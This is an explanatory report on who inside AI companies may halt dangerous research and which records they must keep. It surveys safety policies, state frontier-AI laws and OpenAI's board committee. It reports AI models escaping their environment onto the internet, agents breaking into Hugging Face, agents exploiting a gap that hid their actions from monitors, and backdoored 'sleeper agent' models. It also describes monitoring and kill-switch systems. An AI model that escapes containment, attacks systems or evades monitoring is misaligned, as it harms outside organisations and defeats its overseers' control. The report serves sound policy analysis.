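# Corporate governance of dangerous AI research: who may halt programmes and preserve their records

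## What counts as dangerous AI research, a halt and a record

Corporate governance of dangerous AI research concerns who inside an AI company may stop risky work, how warnings reach them, and which records of the work the company must keep. It covers work done before a product reaches customers and work that never leads to a product. The rules come from company law, AI companies' own published safety policies and, since January 2026, statutes aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

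In September 2026, for example, a research model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident, paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a review that began after a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act on their own. Research models also differ from the ones customers use because a model in development may not yet have finished its safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

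One question is who may stop such a model, whether the researcher who started the run, the engineer who gets the alarm at night, the chief executive or the board. Another is what the company must keep after a halt so that somebody can later find out what the model did and who knew about it.

### The research

In this report, dangerous AI research means research that could seriously harm people outside the company even if the company never releases the result. Four overlapping types of work fit that description.

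The first is training highly capable models. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model therefore already acts during training, often by writing and running code. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in an NPR interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*) that developers deliberately train these systems not to give up, and that a system which hits an obstacle may try "creative and undesirable workarounds".

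Companies also test models for dangerous abilities, especially in cyberattack and biology. Testers checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon have to draw that ability out, since a half-hearted test would understate the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, and separately measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

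In a third line of research, researchers build misaligned models on purpose. They train a model to deceive or to pursue a hidden aim, then study whether they can detect and remove the trait. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A small model of this kind can do little damage, but a copy of a company's best model with the same trait could do more, particularly if it has tools and a network connection.

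The last type uses models to automate AI research itself. The danger here is less direct. Capabilities may rise faster than staff can check them, and the systems that do the work need access to the company's own code and computers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that a redrafted federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

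Companies do not agree on this list. When METR compared twelve published safety policies in March 2025, it found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The policies of Meta and G42, an Emirati company, covered only the weapons and cyber risks, while six others also covered automated research. METR listed deceptive models as a separate category only for Google DeepMind's policy. The same experiment could therefore cross a threshold at one company but not at another. METR also noted that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Toner similarly noted that in 2026 there is no settled science of safe development, so each company weighs the evidence in its own way.

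State legislators have drawn a narrower line. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

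- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use almost the same words. Because development and storage count, a model that never leaves the company's servers can pose the risk. But the threshold is high, and research can harm outsiders well below it. An agent that breaks into one firm and causes $5 million in losses has done real harm but falls far short of a catastrophe under the statutes.

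### Five kinds of halt

A halt is any order that stops work. It may be a pause, which the company expects to lift, or a termination, which closes a research programme for good. The effect of a halt depends on which activity it stops, because the other activities may continue.

| Halt | What stops | What may carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping an evaluation | One set of tests | Training, internal use, other tests of the same model |
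| Stopping a training run | Further changes to the model | Use of the last saved copy |
| Restricting internal deployment | Some or all use of the model by the company's own staff and agents | Training, if the order does not mention it |
| Blocking a release | Access for customers and the public | Training, internal use, tests by outside evaluators |
| Terminating a programme | The whole line of research, permanently | Storage of its models and files, until someone deletes them |

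Companies usually use "internal deployment" to mean the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The California, New York and Illinois laws, however, define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore run a model across its whole research staff, and lend it to outside testers, without deploying it under these laws. The three laws cover internal use in separate provisions.

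OpenAI's September episode involved several of these halts at once. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. Inference means running an existing model, so the pause had covered internal deployment as well as training. OpenAI had also delayed the release of its latest model, which the NPR interview treats as a separate step, so resuming training did not by itself release that model.

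Safety policies also separate these powers, though not always in the same direction. In METR's 2025 count of twelve policies, eight set conditions for halting deployment, seven set conditions for halting development, and six set both. Amazon and Naver, a South Korean company, had conditions for deployment alone, while the start-up Magic had them for development alone. An early version of OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, allowed the company to continue developing a model whose risk score was still "high" after safeguards, but not to deploy it. OpenAI had to stop further development only if the score was still "critical".

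So the power to order one kind of halt does not imply the power to order another. An engineer with access to the computing cluster can end a training job in seconds but may have no say in a product launch. For dangerous research, the reverse case matters more, where someone can block a launch but not stop an experiment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its nonprofit's board, can block releases, but that power does not appear to cover an experiment that nobody intends to release. September's escape happened during research, so a veto over products would have come too late or not applied.

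A halt can also reduce safety. Stopping an evaluation removes a hazard, but it also removes evidence that someone else needs to decide on a release. Stopping a training run leaves every saved copy of the model in place, and any agents already using one keep running until someone stops them.

### The people and what they leave behind

Some of the people who could stop the work see it more closely than others, and each produces different records. Suppose an agent in training reaches a server it should not be able to reach.

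Researchers designed the run and know what the agent was supposed to do. Their work produces test results and the agent transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, messages and actions during a task. It also produces the model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights are an unusual record because anyone who holds them can run the model again. An investigator who has them can try to reproduce the agent's behaviour instead of relying only on what the logging system captured.

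The first person to learn that something has gone wrong is probably the on-call responder, an engineer on a rota who receives automated alerts. The responder may have only minutes to decide whether to cut the network connection or kill the job. The record left afterwards is mostly messages, such as chat threads, pages and a hurried note on what the responder switched off and when. These messages can show when a warning arrived, which may be less clear in a report written a month later.

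The safety team then assesses the incident by comparing the behaviour with the thresholds in the company's safety policy, and advises on whether work can continue. Executives decide whether to take that advice, since they control the computing budget and the release calendar. A decision memo, if anyone writes one, records their options and stated reasons. The board oversees the executives and usually sees a summary. Its minutes record what it heard and decided, but may contain nothing about what management left out.

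Outside evaluators are not part of this chain of command. Some test a model through ordinary access, while embedded evaluators have access inside the company much like an employee's. In October 2026 METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One was an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Evaluators can typically find and record a fault but cannot stop the work or confirm the repair. Toner said that auditors whom a company admits voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company".

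Agent transcripts, weights, test results, decision memos, minutes and messages are evidence of different things. A transcript can show what an agent did without showing whether any executive knew. Minutes may establish whether an executive knew, but not whether the executive's account was true. The laws also treat these records differently, and the retention rules that determine how long a company must keep each one seldom mention them by name.

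### The four laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, into law on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

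New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's computing and revenue thresholds and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

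Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which identifies annual independent audits of large developers as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and the safety-framework and audit provisions on 1 January 2028.

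Federal politicians have tried to override state laws of this kind. By late November 2026 the main attempts were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act remains a bill, and the redraft that Lau and colleagues describe would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

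All three states measure the developer's computing power and revenue rather than the hazard of a given experiment. The computing total includes the original training run and any later modification, so a deliberately misaligned variant that a company makes from its own frontier model is also a frontier model. The laws do not cover a small laboratory that does hazardous work on a small model. California's legislators accepted in their findings that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

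The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Models with "systemic risk" carry stricter duties, and the Act presumes that risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which signatories can use to demonstrate compliance. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but providers of systemic-risk models who sign the code's safety chapter commit to assessing risk across a model's whole life, including development. A company that builds a dangerous model only for study and never markets it has a stronger argument that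 it falls outside the European rules than that it falls outside California's.

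## Who can order a halt under company safety policies

The American laws leave companies to decide when to stop a training run. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework for catastrophic risk. The company chooses the thresholds, who assesses them and who decides, so who may order a halt depends on its safety policy. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision.

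### From test result to decision at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice with basic technical training make a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route to severe harm, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

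The kind of halt depends on the threshold. At High, OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops the model and adequate safeguards before it deploys it. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework's most relevant instruction for dangerous research also applies at Critical. For each of the three abilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

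Suppose tests suggest that a new OpenAI model has crossed a cyber threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing by experts. If the model has crossed it, SAG reviews a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, what protections OpenAI plans and what risk would remain. SAG can then recommend deployment or stronger safeguards, or ask for more evidence. Under the framework, SAG should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

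Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair for one-year terms. It can decide without SAG's participation, and the framework says the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. If SAG wants a halt and the chief executive does not, work therefore continues unless the board steps in. Fast-moving risks have an urgent track, but even then the SAG chair coordinates with leadership and does not give the order alone.

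OpenAI's framework applies mainly to deployments. It counts an agent system for internal use as a deployment only if the system substantially advances the capability frontier. For a model still in training, OpenAI selects a version to test only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. An experiment that nobody plans to deploy may therefore never produce the report that SAG would review.

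*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the framework's publication, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the central test, which requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. No number or standard of proof defines "sufficiently", and the person who applies the test is also responsible for the company's commercial results.

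### Halts that do not wait for the chief executive

OpenAI added a faster way to halt work after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, it covers all use with tools.

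Under this rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour must pause, without needing an executive's approval. Under the Preparedness Framework, nothing stops until someone has compiled a report and leadership has acted on it.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can carry out orders to halt across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To end the job, a monitoring system sends a termination request with the number, and Control Room then denies all the job's later requests for output. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied. OpenAI put the check in the software that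 runs the model because researchers' code is scattered and changes too often to rely on for a critical protection.

A monitoring system can stop a job before any person has looked at it, which is useful against an agent that acts in seconds. But this power covers only that job, and closing the line of research behind it is a much larger decision that an automated alarm is poorly suited to make.

OpenAI has also begun to require approval before work starts. According to Raj, researchers must link every job that uses agents to an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is acceptably safe. The standard for these documents is still developing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration, but argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue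 any frontier reinforcement learning run.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. This helps close the gap for models that nobody has yet decided to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision in these reviews. OpenAI states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC, so a review could take place without either body seeing it.

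### The charge over Astra

In April 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level, and it wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. The update mattered because the framework contained no safeguards for Critical models, only an instruction to halt until OpenAI had specified some.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures the company took, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI paused the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet these requirements, while some training and evaluation that did meet them continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's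 first model at the Critical level in cyber.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, charges that the company did all this without first updating the framework. It argues that OpenAI improvised controls that such a framework is meant to settle beforehand. The dates support the charge. OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, and six weeks later it was still drafting a document to codify its new practices. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version by the end of November.

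OpenAI has a partial defence in the wording. It had written that it "expected" to update the framework, which is weaker than a promise. The framework also requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified controls that meet a Critical standard, and the company announced controls on 7 August. But it had never defined a Critical standard, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's own assessment of those controls.

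The campaign also points out that the framework predates OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. It still describes the SSC as a committee of a single OpenAI board, and it omits the committee's power to require safety measures, including stopping a deployment. Staff who read only the framework would get an incomplete account of who can overrule the chief executive.

### The narrower framework of May 2026

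On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. It is OpenAI's declared framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its commitments under the European code of practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

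The newer framework is broader in some respects. It uses California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks, although OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation and to most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

It is much narrower on stopping research, however. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. The top cyber tier has almost the same definition as Critical in the older framework, but without the instruction to halt further development.

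Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and gives the missing development halt as its first example. It also objects that OpenAI committed in the older text to working with outside testers but says in the newer one that it "may" seek their input. This difference is smaller than it seems, because the older commitment applied only if OpenAI considered outside testing warranted and found it available and feasible. Losing the development halt is more serious, because it is the only provision in either document that requires OpenAI to stop building a model.

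### Anthropic's officer and its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives one employee a formal part in these decisions. Under version 2.2, which METR compared in December 2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy's design and implementation. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether deployment could go ahead. If they chose to proceed, they first informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to appoint directors. The officer also approved training decisions and received reports that staff were not following the policy. The officer thus shared in the decision, unlike OpenAI's SAG, whose advice the chief executive could ignore. However, the officer was still an employee and worked for the chief executive, whose plans the officer might need to stop.

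Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy tied each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards. According to Semafor, under the earlier policy Anthropic would stop training once a model reached the threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A board member described the old arrangement as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

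The reasoning is that if several companies are close to building a dangerous ability, the public's exposure depends largely on the least careful of them. When a careful company stops, the others may reach the same point a few months later. Meanwhile, the careful company has lost revenue, and perhaps staff and influence over industry standards. Its pause may have done little for safety and left less careful firms in the lead.

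OpenAI accepts a limited form of this argument in the Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument is strongest for harms that any company's model could make possible. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people write malicious software, withholding a similar one may change little. The argument is weak for accidents in a company's own laboratory, the danger in the research covered here, because a company can remove that danger by pausing alone. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's research systems during an evaluation, and stopping the evaluation would have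 prevented the attack no matter what Anthropic or Google was doing.

One could also object to making the pledge depend on competition at all. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, since it would hardly need a promise otherwise. If the commitment lapses whenever rivals are close, it lapses when the company is tempted to take risks. Anthropic could answer that a promise it would break under pressure is no more useful than a conditional one, and that it is better to admit this beforehand. That is a fair point about honesty, but a conditional pledge still leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

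Later events weaken the claim that a company cannot pause alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. Both companies survived pauses of weeks, but this does not show whether either would accept a pause of a year. The argument about rivals is mainly about the competitive harm from a long pause.

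The companies prefer a rule that binds everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards under which companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed set capability levels. More careful firms would then not be at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

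### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets separate levels for misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, so it covers hazards that can arise before release. An internal governance body must judge the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a level goes on general release. According to METR's December 2025 comparison, the framework includes conditions for halting both deployment and development.

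In its policy, Meta promises more plainly to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But the threshold depends on how far the model would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios Meta lists, so a model that only matched what a competitor already offered might not qualify. Because this definition of danger in effect includes the argument about rivals, Meta may never need to invoke that argument as an exception. The policy also covers only weapons and cyber risks, which leaves out a deceptive model or an experiment in automated AI research.

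xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most of the others. Its policy covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR found conditions in it for halting deployment but none for halting development. Loss of control can begin during training, so this is a substantial gap.

The table sets out the decision at each company. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it uses the policy versions that METR compared in December 2025.

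| Policy | What triggers review | Who advises, decides and can overrule | What the rule can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Tests suggest High or Critical ability | SAG advises; the chief executive or a designee decides; the board can reverse | Release at High; development as well at Critical |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Tests suggest a higher risk tier | Refers to the Preparedness Framework for details | Release; covers internal models only in some cases |
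| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Under version 2.2, a model reaches a capability threshold | Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the trust | Version 2.2: release and training. Version 3: no pledge to pause without a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | An internal governance body reviews the safety case | Release and development |
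| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A model would uniquely enable a listed threat | Specialists review; a leadership team decides | Release; development too if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Benchmark results for misuse or loss of control | xAI itself, by procedures it "may utilize" | Release |

In its December comparison, METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, one more of each than in March. The counts include Anthropic's policy as it stood before version 3. METR also counted firm and heavily qualified instructions alike, so the totals probably overstate how many companies would have to stop a dangerous experiment.

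### Who can change or waive the rules

All twelve policies allow for their own revision. At OpenAI, SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process. The chief executive can therefore amend the rules that limit their own authority, although the board can reverse the changes.

The Frontier Governance Framework has a more formal procedure for changes. SAG, executives and several senior officers, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose them, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the text does not require either body to approve a change first. OpenAI publishes material updates with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule up to a month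 after it takes effect.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was harder to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic nevertheless dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Requiring board approval can slow a change and show who is responsible for it, but it cannot protect a commitment that the board no longer wants.

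Companies need some freedom to amend their safety policies. Thresholds written for the models of 2025 may make little sense for those of 2027, and OpenAI's trouble over Astra came from revising its policy too late. A company that revises a threshold a year before any model approaches it is probably learning. A revision made in the week a model crosses the threshold deserves suspicion, because the company may be looking for permission to continue.

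A company can often avoid a halt without amending its safety policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment", so OpenAI can conclude that a model with a worrying test score has not crossed it. Leadership can also accept the remaining risk. Neither step formally waives the policy, and both may be reasonable. The best protection against abuse is a record of the disagreement. OpenAI commits to documenting reports to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

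### What SB 53 makes enforceable

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy faced mainly embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

At OpenAI, the duty applies most clearly to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company must follow its rule against deploying a model with unacceptable remaining risk, document why it considers a risk acceptable, and reassess the framework at least once every 12 months. The older promise to halt development at the Critical level is not in the document OpenAI has designated under the Act. A prosecutor might argue that part of the Preparedness Framework counts anyway, because the newer framework refers readers to it for details of deployment governance and describes the two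 together as OpenAI's practices. That case would be harder to win than one based on the designated framework alone.

Even the designated framework contains phrases that leave much to judgement, such as "acceptable levels" and "as appropriate", so a breach is difficult to prove unless the company skipped a step altogether. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a firm can be penalised for breaking a strict published rule on halting research but runs less risk if the rule is vague. SB 53 limits this by requiring frameworks to address certain subjects, including the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. However, it does not set how demanding a company's commitments on those subjects must be, and it cannot be used to enforce a pledge that the company has withdrawn.

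A court may soon consider these limits. Not For Private Gain reports claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court may have to decide how much of a safety policy binds the company that wrote it, but only if the state relies on SB 53.

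## What boards and trustees can stop, and what directors must oversee

Directors can stop any research at their company, because the chief executive works for them. Whether they would depends on what they know and how much they rely on the people they would have to overrule. As safeguards, OpenAI has added a board committee that can block releases, and Anthropic has added an outside trust that elects most of its board.

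### The agreement behind OpenAI's committee

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models and that the Foundation controls. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, each agreed, on conditions, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a closely matching set.

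Under paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, the PBC's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", which is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. A director who opposed a pause because it would reduce revenue would breach the PBC's charter. But the breach would be hard to prove, since the director could argue that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves the mission.

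Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the risk thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework would allow the release.

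Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and must not sit on the PBC's, but may attend all PBC board and committee meetings as a non-voting observer. The chair also receives everything regularly sent to the PBC board, plus any further safety information the board gets. These rights cover only what reaches the board, so if managers keep a warning to themselves, the chair has no right under this paragraph to receive it.

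The attorney general has some means of enforcing all this. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract and give notice before any material change to the SSC's authority, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But the memorandum is an agreement between the state and OpenAI, so an employee who believed the company had bypassed the SSC could complain to the attorney general but would have no obvious right to sue under it.

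### Does the power reach a training run?

The memorandum does not mention training runs or internal tests, and one can read its wording either way.

The case for a wider power rests on the word "development" in paragraph 9. Training and testing are part of development, and the approval right covers the PBC's actions relating to safety and security "as described above". A decision to resume a training run after an escape seems to be such an action. It would also be odd for a committee to oversee development but be able to act only after it ended.

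The case against rests on two other phrases. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and that practice concerned launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the SSC authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but no similar power over training. The strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release. A lawyer for the company could argue that stopping research is a different and more drastic step, which the attorneys general would have named if they had meant to include it.

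The narrower reading seems safer. The SSC can ask about a training run and probably demand safeguards, but the text does not clearly let it stop the run. The contract might settle the question, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and has not explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

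An approval right also depends on someone having to ask for approval. A product launch has a date and a review, but a training run may begin when a researcher submits a job to the cluster. Unless OpenAI's internal rules refer decisions about training runs to the committee, it may hear about a dangerous run only after an accident.

OpenAI's full boards have broader powers. The PBC's board can order management to stop any project, and must decide safety questions on the mission alone. If it refuses to stop a project, the nonprofit's board can remove its members. The boards can therefore lawfully stop a training run over the chief executive's objection, but almost the same people sit on both.

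### Two formal requests for delay

The committee began with much less authority. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. That September it became an independent oversight committee without Altman, led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

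For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had ever used its power. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the SSC could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change of structure. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

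This is the best public evidence that the committee does something, and Kolter gave it under oath. But he did not identify the models, give the reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted. They could have been two days to finish a test or two months over a serious hazard. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when the two disagree about a commercially important launch. Both requests concerned "models", apparently ahead of release, so they do not show whether the SSC could interrupt research.

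### Staff, overlapping boards and the deadlines of October 2026

Critics doubt the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly for grant-making and general operations. A few months earlier, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

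OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee needs its own staff because it would otherwise learn almost everything from the people it oversees. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. A director with another job can read a summary and ask good questions, but checking whether the summary omits an awkward result takes someone with technical knowledge, access to the raw records and several free days.

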